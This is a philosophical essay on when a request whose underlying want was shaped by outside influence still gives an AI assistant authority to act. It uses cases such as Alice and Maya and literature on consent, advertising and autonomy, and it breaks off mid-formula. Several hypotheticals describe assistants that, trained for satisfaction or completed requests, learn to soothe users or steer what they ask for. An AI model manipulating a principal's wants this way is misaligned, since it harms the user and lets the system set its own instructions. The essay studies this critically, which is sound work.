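# When a Shaped Request Still Carries Authority over an AI System

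## Requests, principals and the ways wants are shaped

An AI assistant that books travel, sends messages or buys groceries usually acts because somebody asked it to. The request specifies the action and also makes it permissible, since buying groceries without being asked would misuse the person's money. But people ask for things because they want them, and other people, companies and machines can change what they want. Does a request still permit the action when an outside influence produced the want behind it? This question is hardest when the influence came from the system that carries out the request.

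Philosophers have long asked a similar question about choices between people, mostly in work on consent, manipulation and autonomy (governing one's own life by wants and values that count as one's own). The question becomes practical for an AI system because the system has to do something when the request arrives.

### Principals and the licence a request gives

A principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI system should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in nearly this sense. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Web pages, documents, other people in the conversation and other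 AI agents are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note that the email contains them but should not simply carry them out.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a comparable ordering. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

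A request licenses an action when it removes an objection that the action would otherwise face. A locksmith who opens a front door is doing a job if the owner requested it and breaking in if not. The licence covers only what the person asked for, not extras the helper would like to add, and only matters that are the person's to decide. Askell and colleagues illustrate both limits with a software example. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the way the user wants. If Claude notices other bugs, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them.

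A request has authority when it gives the system sufficient licence to do what the person asks, within the system's other limits, such as the law or the safety of third parties. Authority in this sense has little to do with wisdom, and many foolish requests have it.

A request-anchored system acts only to fulfil a principal's request and treats that request as its licence to act. Other designs act on an estimate of what the person would like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the common assumption that an AI system serves a single principal well when it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible. A system built on that assumption might buy someone a sofa because it predicts that they would be pleased, whereas a request-anchored system would wait to be asked. Waiting leaves the initiative with the person, and the system doesn't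 need a theory of what is good for them, but it also means that a great deal depends on the request.

The design descends from a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, which he defined as tasks performed to serve a client. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had instead pictured a single powerful agent with open-ended goals of its own. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short reference entry on the Alignment Forum, describes such a service as delivering bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is a translation system, which can draw on very wide knowledge of the world and still only translate. He counted interpreting requests and asking for clarification among the tasks that AI would perform. He thought such services could avoid much of the danger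 from machines with aims of their own, but he warned that a system that gives people what they think they want can still harm them, and that people will welcome some services that harm them. He proposed optimising advice for how well it works if the client takes it, not for getting the client to take it, though he expected competition for customers to push the other way.

Today's assistants only partly fit the pure design. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as the words of the request. OpenAI moved further in the same direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which calls for models that go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions and values, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Reading for intention works well when a request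 is badly worded, but it helps less when the want itself has been shaped, because an influence that changes what a person asks for usually changes what they intend too.

### Alice's two requests

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those requests and help her order fast food.

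Both instructions are clear, come from the same principal and concern her own life. If the latest instruction always wins, Alice gets her meal but loses the power to bind herself, which was the help she wanted. If the earlier one wins, a decision she made on one worried afternoon binds her from then on, even if she has recovered or learned that the diet was pointless. Existing guidance does not settle which should win. Askell and colleagues ask for more caution towards instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than towards instructions that make Claude more conservative, which slightly favours the earlier instruction. But ordering dinner is hardly unusual behaviour, and if anyone had the right to lift the restriction, Alice did.

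Nobody has influenced Alice so far in this example. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. The assistant soothes her, and she begins to eat unhealthily as a routine, feels no guilt about it, and is truly satisfied. Looking back, she endorses the influence. But when she gave the first instruction, she might have found this outcome horrifying and called the soothing manipulative. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences should have "authority and legitimacy", and build a formal model of changing preferences to compare possible answers.

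The request for fast food could be worded identically in both stories. Alice's contentment doesn't distinguish them either, since it is real in the story with the soothing. The stories differ in how she came to want the food. In the second story she makes a shaped request, meaning one whose underlying want an identifiable outside influence changed or created. Whoever or whatever exerted the influence is the shaper. Here the shaper is the assistant, which makes the result close to circular, because the assistant treats a want it produced as permission to act.

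Shaped requests can still have authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready-made, and outside influences constantly affect that process. Alice's first request, for protection from fast food, had causes too, perhaps a diagnosis or a frightening talk with a doctor. If influence alone were enough to cancel a request, it would cancel that one as well as her later request for the food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should answer to the ideal of a good assistant instead of to preferences as such. That is a sensible shift, but it leaves open the hard question of what a good assistant would do when Alice asks for a burger.

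### Five routes to the same order

Alice's case combines a promise to herself, an illness and a long stretch of soothing, so a simpler, invented example makes it easier to compare kinds of influence. Maya has an assistant that can spend her money but does so only when she asks. One evening she tells it to order a meal subscription at £40 a month. She is an adult, the money is hers, and she says plainly what she wants. Her request is identical in five versions of the story, which differ only in what leads up to it.

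1. Information. Maya learns a true fact about her present spending: takeaway meals cost her £65 last month, about twice what she would have guessed. The influence works by correcting a belief.
2. Argument. Maya hears a case for subscribing that starts from her time. Shopping and cooking take up several evenings a week, she has said that she wants those evenings for a language course, and so the subscription is worth its price to her. She can inspect each step and reject it.
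3. Framing. Maya has seen the price as £40 a month and was not tempted. Then she sees it restated as about £1.33 a day. No fact has changed, only the way of presenting it.
4. Habit. Every evening for three months a prompt on Maya's phone suggests that she order a meal. By the end she orders most nights without much thought, and the subscription is simply the next thing to tap.
5. Exploitation of a bias. Maya sees a countdown that gives her ten minutes to claim the price. The countdown is false, since the price will be the same tomorrow. It appears late on her payday, because records of her past purchases show that she spends freely then.

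The list is not ordered from least to most wrong. A true fact can mislead by leaving something out, as Maya's £65 would if most of it had gone on one birthday dinner. Framing is hard to avoid, because anyone who states the price of a subscription has to choose a period. £40 a month is also £480 a year, and a friend who wanted to talk her out of it might well pick the yearly figure. Each prompt that built the habit was easy to ignore, and the influence came from the whole series. The countdown combines a lie with careful timing, and a person might object to either one alone. Most people would call the countdown manipulation. Whether the daily price or the evening prompts also count depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers dispute.

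Any of these influences could also have come from a different shaper. A friend could have told Maya about her takeaway bill over lunch. The seller could have put the countdown on its own website, with the assistant playing no part until she gave the order. The assistant could have made the argument about her time without being asked, or the company that provides it could have designed the evening prompts to raise its revenue. Providers are aware of that last possibility, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes among the company's public commitments an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. Sometimes there is no particular shaper, as when everyone in Maya's office happens to have a subscription.

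The seller's countdown also shows a gap in the rules about principals, which stop the seller from instructing the assistant directly but not from influencing Maya to do so. If the seller's web page contained a hidden instruction to buy, a well-built assistant would ignore it because the page is not a principal. But if the countdown leads Maya to give the same instruction, it has a principal's full standing.

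### Three questions about Maya's order

Arguments about cases like these tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the influence was wrong depends on the conduct of whoever exerted it. A seller who shows Maya a false countdown does something wrong even if she ignores it.

*Is the want Maya's own?* This question is about her autonomy, and the shaper's behaviour alone doesn't settle it. Suppose she had been comparing meal services for weeks and had already settled on this one, so the countdown only determined when she ordered. The want is then hers, even though the seller lied to her. With the evening prompts, the want may not be hers even if nobody wronged her. Perhaps she switched the prompts on herself and all of them were accurate, but three months later she notices that she orders food without ever having decided to. Askell and colleagues touch on this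 question when they accept only those forms of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection.

*May the assistant act on the request?* This question is about the system and whether the request has authority over it. Even if the want is entirely Maya's own, the assistant might not be permitted to place the order, for instance if the only card on file belongs to her employer. Arguably, the assistant may also act on a want that is not fully hers when the sum is small and she can cancel in the morning, just as a waiter serves dessert without looking into why the customer wants it. The same doubt about a want would matter far more if Maya were asking the assistant to commit her savings.

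Much of the disagreement is over how these questions connect. One can hold that a wrong done to Maya cancels her request, or that her request is cancelled only if the want behind it is not her own. One can also hold that neither matters as long as she asked clearly and the order is within her rights. Believing that the seller owes Maya a refund does not settle whether the assistant should have placed the order.

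### Between obeying and refusing

It also matters that the assistant can do more than obey or refuse. Refusal is a heavy response to a request for a £40 subscription, and a view that seems absurd when those are the only two options may seem reasonable once milder responses are available.

The assistant can tell Maya what it knows about the influence, for example that the countdown is false and the price will be the same tomorrow. It can ask her again without a countdown, stating the price as £40 a month, which is £480 a year. It can hold the order until the morning after payday. Or it can suggest independent advice, from a friend or from a service with no stake in the sale. Independent advice matters most when the assistant itself shaped her request, since anything more it tells her is further influence from the same source.

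Maya did not ask for a warning or a delay, so these responses might seem to break the rules of a request-anchored design. Drexler's list of tasks suggests that if clarifying a request is part of the service, checking it need not count as acting without one. Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction in their software example, between telling the user about an extra bug and going ahead to fix it. Disclosure and a second question are more like telling the user about the bug. Waiting is more doubtful, because a delay overrides Maya for as long as it lasts, and if an offer really does end at midnight, a delay until morning amounts to a refusal.

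Each of the milder responses has drawbacks. An assistant that queries every purchase becomes a nuisance, and people soon learn to click past its questions. Asking again can itself put pressure on the person. The assistant can disclose an influence only if it knows the influence took place, which is likely if the assistant exerted it and much less likely if a friend did so in person. How much of this trouble is worth taking depends on what gives a request its authority. Maya's five versions are the test for each of the views that follow.

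## The view that a clear request is enough

On the simplest view, the assistant should order Maya's subscription in all five versions. She is a competent adult spending her own money, and she has asked for something she understands. The formation history of a want, meaning how it arose, doesn't affect whether the request has authority. A defender of this view can agree that the seller behaved badly, and even that the want isn't fully Maya's own, and still hold that the assistant should place the order. Company rules that treat a user's instructions as the main signal of what the user wants are close to this view, though they leave room for exceptions.

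Most of the case for this view concerns what an assistant would have to do if a clear request were not enough. The view can sound naive because it seems to overlook how other people influence what a person asks for.

### Reasons not to look behind a request

Every want has outside causes, including Alice's plea to be kept away from fast food, so influence alone can't take away a request's authority. But that doesn't make all influences equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the counterexample of a job applicant on a crowded subway train. Some jostling is inevitable, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

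Because the fact that influence is everywhere is not enough to defend this view, its defenders also appeal to the right to decide. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), the philosophers Millum and Bromwich describe a competent adult as having a right to make his own decisions and a claim that others not make them for him. Such a right would be worth little if it lapsed whenever someone chose badly. People also seem to value it above good results. In *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987), the philosopher Roger Crisp argues that you would refuse to let someone take over your decisions even if they proved that doing so would give you far more of everything else you care about. Crisp was arguing against advertisers, but his point applies equally well to an assistant that overrules people for their own good.

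On this view, the right belongs to the person as she is now, so Alice's decision to order the burger takes priority, even though this means she can't use the assistant to bind her future choices.

Defenders also worry about power. To judge whether something had shaped Maya's order, the assistant would need to know what she had read, whom she had talked to and how tired she was. Records like these let a seller time a countdown for her payday. The assistant would also need discretion to act on its judgement. Suppose Maya asks to cancel her meal subscription after seeing a rival's advertisement. A provider that earns a commission on the subscription would benefit if its assistant decided that the advertisement had shaped her request and kept the payments going. If Maya protested, the assistant could attribute her protest to the advertisement too.

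In *Socialism* (1922), the economist Ludwig von Mises argued against paternalism. He called entrepreneurs the consumer's "obedient servants" and said it is not their business to prescribe what the consumer enjoys, even if that is poison. A defender of clear requests shares his suspicion of servants who think they know better, but needn't go so far, because the system's other limits still apply.

Finally, if Maya's request doesn't guide the assistant, something else must. An older request of hers also had causes, the provider has its own interests, and a forecast of what she would want with better information comes from the system she was supposed to be directing. David Braybrooke argued that consumers' wants owe much to advertising, since people with better information and a wider choice might want something quite different. In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), the philosopher Robert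 Arrington scornfully replied that people would always want different things if they and the world were different, and that this is as true of the desire for shelter as of the desire for hair dye.

But the change in Maya's case could be as small as learning that the countdown is false. The assistant doesn't need to predict what she would want then, since it can tell her and ask again. The lack of a safer source of instructions is a good reason not to replace Maya's judgement, but it is hardly a reason against giving her a fact or asking her twice, because the decision stays with her either way.

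### How much the person has to understand

The view also needs a standard for when someone understands what she is asking for, and Millum and Bromwich offer a low one. They call consent valid when it waives a right, so that an act that would have violated the right no longer does. The person must be competent, consent voluntarily, and understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to.

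Knowing what one consents to is the difficult part, since nobody knows everything about an act. Millum and Bromwich argue that the two parties must share an understanding of how their rights and duties towards each other will change. They share it when communication succeeds, that is, when the hearer takes the speaker to mean what she intends to convey. In their example, a doctor asks to insert a needle into Vincent's arm for a muscle biopsy. Vincent agrees, picturing the thin needle used for a blood test, but the biopsy needle is so wide that he would have refused had he seen it. If he took "needle" to cover any medical needle, he has consented to the wide one. If he took it to mean a blood-test needle while the doctor meant specifically the wide one, communication failed and he has consented to nothing.

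Maya makes a request, while Vincent answers one, but the same match in understanding matters. She must know that she is giving an instruction, not just remarking that a meal service sounds nice. She must also know what counts as placing an order and that she is free not to place one. She and the assistant must mean the same thing by "subscription". If she means one trial box and the assistant thinks she means £40 every month, she has not authorised the monthly payment. She doesn't have to know how the food tastes or whether another service is cheaper.

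To explain why so little is enough, Millum and Bromwich compare two versions of a story about Miguel, a cancer patient who agrees to an experimental injection. In one, the injection carries a risk that no scientist has discovered. His consent is still valid, since otherwise nobody could consent to an experimental drug. In the other, his doctor knows about a risk and withholds it, and his consent is invalid. The doctor tells him the same facts in both versions, and he understands them equally well, so his understanding can't explain the difference. They attribute it to the doctor's conduct. By withholding something she has reason to think he would find relevant, she exercises illegitimate control over his decision. If Miguel had already heard about the risk from someone else, she would still wrong him by trying to control him, but the attempt would fail and his consent would be valid.

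A defender who borrows only the theory's low standard for understanding therefore leaves out part of the theory. Under the full theory, a clear and well-understood request can still lack authority because somebody controlled the decision behind it.

How much a person must disclose probably depends on the relationship. Tibor Machan, in *Advertising: The Whole or Only Some of the Truth?*, argued that merchants owe strangers honesty but need not volunteer that a shop down the road is cheaper, though he made exceptions for special relationships such as friendship. Maya's relationship with an assistant that acts on her behalf looks closer to those exceptions than to a stranger's relationship with a merchant.

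The theory still leaves the defender a fallback, because people can act permissibly on consent that turns out to be invalid. Millum and Bromwich discuss a man who asks to borrow his neighbour's lawn blower. She thinks he said lawn mower and says yes. He does nothing wrong by taking the blower, but if he had asked to keep it, she would have grounds to ask for it back once they discovered the mistake. An assistant that has no idea about the seller's countdown is in the borrower's position, but an assistant that itself showed Maya the countdown is not.

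### Whether a supplier can create the wants it serves

Economists and philosophers have argued over a similar problem with advertisers in the assistant's place. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. Galbraith thought there would be every reason to find him the goods, however odd the wants. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them further, the man might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith concluded that nobody can justify production by the wants it satisfies if it also created them. He compared economists who ignored this to a humanitarian who collects money for more hospital beds but refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to keep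 the beds full.

Galbraith was criticizing consumer sovereignty, which he described in a later edition as giving final economic authority to the people the economic system serves. It is the market version of the view that a clear request is enough.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that production creates wants but denied that much follows from this. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want nearly everything by seeing what others have. Nobody wanted novels before anyone wrote them, and schools try to give children a taste for literature. If created wants were unimportant, literature would be worthless. Hayek also denied that any producer determines what people want. Each producer is one of many influences pulling in different directions, and the consumer still chooses between them. But he conceded that if a producer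 could deliberately determine wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

The example of literature is a good answer to the claim that learned wants count for less. But it doesn't refute Galbraith's narrower point that a supplier can't use demand it created as proof of its usefulness. An assistant that talks Maya into a subscription and then arranges it promptly has not shown that it serves her well.

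Arrington shifted the dispute from whether created wants matter to whether advertisers control people. On his definition, one person controls another's behaviour if he intends the other to act in a certain way, his intention brings the act about, and he intends to secure every necessary condition for it. He thought advertisers seldom go that far, since they work with desires people already have. An advertisement for hair dye, for example, appeals to a man's existing wish to look young. Arrington also held that a want acquired from advertising is a person's own if he accepts it, and he took people's habit of buying the same products again without regret as evidence that they usually do. But he accepted that advertising could violate autonomy, as it would if a firm found a subliminal technique that drove everyone to buy Lear jets and starve.

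Crisp replied that persuasive advertising, unlike informative advertising, removes the possibility of decision. Someone who reads about a sale and picks a jacket for its colour and price has made a decision, but cinema-goers who buy ice cream because of messages flashed too briefly to notice have not. Crisp challenged Arrington's definition by imagining an evil genius who has put electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig by linking the dance to the man's own desire for power. Because the genius relies on a desire that was already there, Arrington's definition absurdly implies that he doesn't control the man. Repeat purchases didn't persuade Crisp either, since they may only show that the advertising is still working.

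The philosopher Tom Beauchamp also objected to such advertising, but he treated influence as a matter of degree. Villarán, in *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* (2017), uses Beauchamp's "continuum of influences" to show that deception is one kind of manipulation. On this continuum, an advertiser can manipulate a buyer without controlling him completely. Beauchamp also spoke of "manipulative" advertising where Crisp said "persuasive". Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation* (2020), points out that Beauchamp's word has the advantage of leaving room for advertisements that persuade by giving reasons, which nobody objects to.

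Crisp's electrode example does refute Arrington's definition. A defender of clear requests can't use the fact that Maya already liked eating to argue that nobody controlled her. Crisp's case is weaker for actual advertising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the popular picture of subliminal messages wildly exaggerated, and cites Michael Phillips, who in 1997 assembled a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertisers' power, though he agreed that some advertising is manipulative. But Hayek's and Arrington's concessions matter more here. Neither held that the origin of a want never counts. They thought advertisers, as they knew them, rarely had enough power for it to matter.

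### When the assistant produces the requests

An assistant might have that power. Suppose the developers of Maya's assistant trained it to complete as many requests as possible without drawing complaints. That objective rewards the assistant for influencing what she asks for. Helping with her language course takes many steps and often disappoints her, while meal orders take seconds and almost never go wrong. Over a year, the assistant suggests food when she is tired and brings up the course less and less, until most of her requests are for food. Her requests are all clear, the assistant now completes nearly all of them, and she has no complaints.

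Little of what reassured Hayek applies here. He relied on competition between producers, but this assistant also influences which competitors Maya hears about. He thought that even people under pressure from a single producer would soon be influenced more by other consumers' example. That helps less if her friends use the same assistant, or if it fits its suggestions to her alone. The worry about power now also counts against treating a clear request as enough, because a system that may shape requests and must obey them can largely determine its own instructions. The request also falls short on the minimal account of understanding, because the assistant has reason to think Maya would want to know why it keeps suggesting meals and doesn't tell her, much like the doctor who held back the risk.

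Defenders reply that developers should forbid the assistant from influencing what users want but still let the resulting requests count. The town should stop Galbraith's doctor from driving at pedestrians, but the people he has hit still need hospital beds. If the assistant discounted Maya's requests, she would suffer for a wrong that it did to her, and it would decide which of her wants were genuine after tampering with them itself. A ban applies to the assistant's conduct, which developers can test without examining Maya's mind.

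Against an assistant that quietly refuses, this seems to me decisive in every respect but one.

The injured pedestrians need beds no matter who ran them over, but Maya has no comparable need for a subscription. The assistant's main reason to order it is that she asked, and that reason is weaker if the assistant caused her to ask.

A ban also gives developers a rule but doesn't settle what the assistant should do when the ban has failed and the order arrives. If it covered only intended influence, in line with Arrington's definition of control, it would miss cases like Alice's, where the assistant learned to soothe her without anyone planning it. To write the ban, developers must also separate forbidden influence from useful advice, a judgement defenders had hoped to avoid by ignoring where wants come from. But developers can record an assistant's behaviour, so they are better placed to make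 that judgement about it than an assistant is to make it about Maya's reasons.

The reply works better if it also requires the assistant to tell Maya when it has reason to think it shaped her request, and to ask again before acting. Maya still makes the final decision, so defenders can accept this requirement with little compromise to their anti-paternalism. But in accepting it, they concede that her first request, however clear, was not quite enough.

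### The verdicts on Maya's order

In its pure form, the view implies that the AI should place the order in all five versions. Millum and Bromwich's conditions complicate some of these cases.

The assistant should consider the order in which it gives information. Maya learned a true fact about her spending and acted on it. If the assistant gave her the £65 figure and knew that most of the money had gone on one birthday dinner, it should have mentioned the dinner first.

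With argument, it should order without hesitation, since she could inspect each step and reject it.

Framing makes no difference as long as Maya knows that £40 will leave her account every month, and she does, because she saw the monthly price before the daily one. Someone who had seen only £1.33 a day might think they could pay for single days, and then they and the assistant would understand the order differently.

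Acting out of habit doesn't invalidate the request either, even if Maya gave it little thought. But she must know what the button does when she taps it. If she thinks it orders only tonight's dinner, she hasn't asked for a subscription, and the assistant should explain what the button does.

The false countdown changes neither the meals nor the price, so on the pure view the assistant should order and leave Maya to complain to the seller. Many people will find that hard to accept, and the fuller theory of consent partly supports them. An assistant that knows the countdown is false should tell her that the price will be the same tomorrow, and order if she still says yes. If the assistant put up the countdown itself and the trick worked, her request is invalid until she confirms it knowing the truth, and only the pure view would have the assistant order before then.

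## The view that the person must endorse the want on reflection

A man who is trying to stop drinking might make a clear request for a case of wine while wishing he didn't want it. He understands what he is buying and has the money, so if a clear request is enough, his order carries as much authority as anyone else's.

A more demanding view adds that a shaped request has authority only if the person endorses the want behind it, meaning that they approve, on reflection, of having the want and of being moved by it. Where the want came from doesn't matter in itself. Arrington used this idea in his defence of advertising, and the rule about reliance on Claude in Anthropic's constitution is also based on it.

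### Willing and unwilling addicts

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, which are desires to do things, such as take a drug, and they also have desires about those desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. A man who is curious about what craving heroin feels like may want the craving without wanting it to move him to act, in which case he has a desire about a desire but not a second-order volition.

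Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he sides with refraining. He struggles, always loses, and can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the desire his own. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants this craving to move him.

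Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, but his distinction extends naturally to requests. If the unwilling addict asked an assistant to order the drug, an assistant that obeyed would be helping him act on a craving he wants to resist.

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also makes autonomy depend on whether a person identifies with what motivates him, but he adds that the process of identification must not have been influenced in ways that make it alien to the person. He calls this requirement procedural independence, and spelling it out means distinguishing influences that subvert people's ability to reflect from those that improve it. The requirement does not restrict influences on the want itself, so a baker may let the smell of bread drift into the street to make passers-by hungry, but may not secretly give them a drug that stops them from having second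 thoughts.

### Why influence need not count against a request

The condition suits shaped requests because it doesn't treat influence as a defect. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies Frankfurt's distinction to the algorithms that choose what people see online, and gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She recognises, and eventually endorses, a desire to paint only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Other people influenced both of her wants, but the two differ in whether she endorses them.

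The standard is also the requester's own, but a record of her behaviour isn't enough to apply it. As Brown points out, someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, may think such videos are a waste of time, or may have been talking to a spouse. A request is better evidence than a pause, but the example of the man ordering wine shows that it doesn't always reveal whether the person endorses the want.

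The sensible reading of this view is that a person must be disposed to stand by the want if she considers it. If people had to reflect before every request, hardly any grocery order would meet the requirement. Frankfurt didn't demand such reflection. He noted that some people who want to be kind are naturally moved by kindness, without forethought or effort. An assistant can ask the person whether she stands by the want, although the question may influence her answer, as the colleague's question did.

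### The regress of higher desires

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), asked why a second-order volition should represent the person at all, since it is only another desire. Adding it to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special standing, and someone could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question again, and so on without end.

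Frankfurt anticipated this problem and replied that a person can stop the series by committing himself decisively. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has decided that no further question remains. Watson found this reply arbitrary, because refusing to go to a higher level doesn't explain why the level at which one stops has any authority. In 1987 Frankfurt added that a commitment is decisive when the person believes that no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind.

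Watson proposed looking at what people value instead of at layers of desire. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say make up a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. She can reject some of these values only by relying on other values, so she can't step back from all of them at once. Watson also thought that people mostly ask which course of action is worth pursuing, and seldom which of their desires should move them.

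An assistant can manage the endless series by stopping once Maya answers without reservation. Watson's approach suggests that it should ask whether the subscription is worth £40 a month to her, rather than whether she wants to want it. The problem about authority is harder, because her answer settles the matter only if the questioning can rightly stop at her values, and somebody may have influenced those too.

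### When the shaper installs the approval

In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a 1988 survey of work on autonomy, Christman imagines a hypnotist who implants a desire along with an instruction to keep identifying with it, even after the victim learns about the hypnosis. The victim has no reservations and believes that no inquiry would change his mind, so his commitment is as decisive as anyone's. Christman also discusses a more ordinary case, in which a woman's upbringing leads her to see a subservient domestic life as her true calling. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes more generally that appealing to higher desires can never guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination may have produced those desires too.

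Sometimes the lower desire may even be the better guide. Christman reports an objection from Marilyn Friedman about a woman who has been conditioned to hold strict principles of domestic duty. She hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it, and her resentment seems to reveal more about her than her principles do.

Frankfurt was prepared to accept manufactured approval. In a footnote he supposes that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on.

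That is a defensible position about blame, but it doesn't give the other person permission to supply the drug. If a dealer is fully responsible for a customer's addiction, he can hardly treat the customer's enthusiasm as permission to sell. Alice's assistant is in a similar position because it produced both her appetite and her approval of the soothing, even though she may be responsible for what she eats and her approval may be sincere.

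Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence deals with the hypnotist directly, because he tampered with his victim's ability to reflect. But if a further act of endorsement has to show that the reflection was independent, the regress returns, as Irving Thalberg objected. If facts about how the reflection came about show it instead, then endorsing the want is no longer enough, and formation history matters after all. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways of answering the regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman appeal to the structure of a person's attitudes, while Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele appeal to the procedure behind them. Christman later developed his own historical conditions.

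The objection succeeds against a test that requires only endorsement, because a skilled enough shaper can shape the endorsement as well as the want. Dworkin's added condition solves this problem only to the extent that we can identify which influences subvert reflection, and he leaves that to be worked out.

### Acting on a want one disowns

Requiring endorsement can also be too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that "identifying with a desire" is ambiguous. If it means merely acknowledging that the desire is one's own, an addict can identify with a craving he cannot control. If it means approving of the desire, people lack autonomy wherever they fall short of their own standards, and they fall short in nearly every part of life.

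In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister describes people who act deliberately on attitudes they think unreasonable. For example, Sally is afraid of flying. She knows planes are far safer than the car she drives every day, but when she plans a holiday she treats the fear as decisive and goes by road. Some people build their sense of themselves around such attitudes, like the neurotic characters in Woody Allen's films.

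Bratman and David Velleman amended Frankfurt's theory to require that a person treat the desire as a justifying reason for action. Killmister argues that this still conflates two kinds of endorsement, since a person can judge an attitude unreasonable and still take it as a reason to act. On this view, Sally is less autonomous in one respect and more autonomous in another, which a single verdict would hide.

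An assistant must either book the hire car or not, and it should clearly book it. Sally doesn't approve of having the fear, but she approves of letting it decide how she travels, and that should be enough for a request. Bratman would set a stricter standard, since he holds that a desire doesn't count as endorsed if it moves someone only because she aims to be rid of it. Sally might fail that test if she drives merely to escape the distress of flying, yet she would still be entitled to her hire car. The weaker condition still separates her from the man ordering wine, provided he objects to acting on his craving. If he only regrets his taste for wine and has decided to enjoy it tonight, he is in Sally's position.

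### The contented slave

The view so far sets no limits on what a person may endorse. Philosophers call such accounts of autonomy content-neutral. Dworkin accepts that someone could define himself as a slave, endorse his desire to act at the command of others, and still be autonomous. On a content-neutral account, nuns, soldiers and devoted carers can also count as autonomous, even if outsiders find their lives too obedient.

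Defenders of substantive accounts think it goes too far. Some of them, including Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana, require a person to be independent of others' control in forming her desires and plans, even if she first submitted to that control voluntarily. Others, as Knutzen (2020) describes in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, hold that autonomy partly consists in being able to recognise and act on the norms that apply to one's choices. The danger is that "autonomous" ends up covering only the ways of life that a theorist approves of. Freyenhagen answers in *Autonomy's Substance* that an account can contain values without being oppressive, and that in a liberal society the real issue is whether reasonable people could accept those values.

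An assistant could face a modern version of the contented slave case if a user, Maya, told it to run her life from now on and to ignore her if she ever objected. On a content-neutral account, her endorsement is enough to give the whole instruction authority. On a substantive account, the assistant should at least refuse to ignore her objections. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) supports roughly this limit. It contrasts satisfying a preference that a system induced with the flourishing that comes from an informed, endorsed and revisable commitment, and it warns of AI delegates that pursue a person's stated objective while narrowing her capacity to revise it. Requiring that Maya be able to change her mind adds little to the requirement that she endorse the want, and it is far easier to defend than a list of acceptable lives. It would not affect a meal subscription that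 she can cancel.

### A version for AI systems

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) turn reflective endorsement into a constraint on what an AI system may do. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and identities, and abstract values. Frankfurt's higher-order desires belong to the third layer. Together, the layers make up a person's preference state, θ. At each step, the system's action and how it presents information affect the world, the person's beliefs and the next value of θ.

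The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's wellbeing, but only by policies that meet several constraints. For reflective endorsement, Kanwal and Tran take the whole course of events, τ, and judge it from the person's preference state at the end, θ_T. The measure of dissatisfaction, D(τ; θ_T), is high if the person would by then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. A policy is admissible if

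D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where ε is the dissatisfaction that the designers are willing to tolerate.

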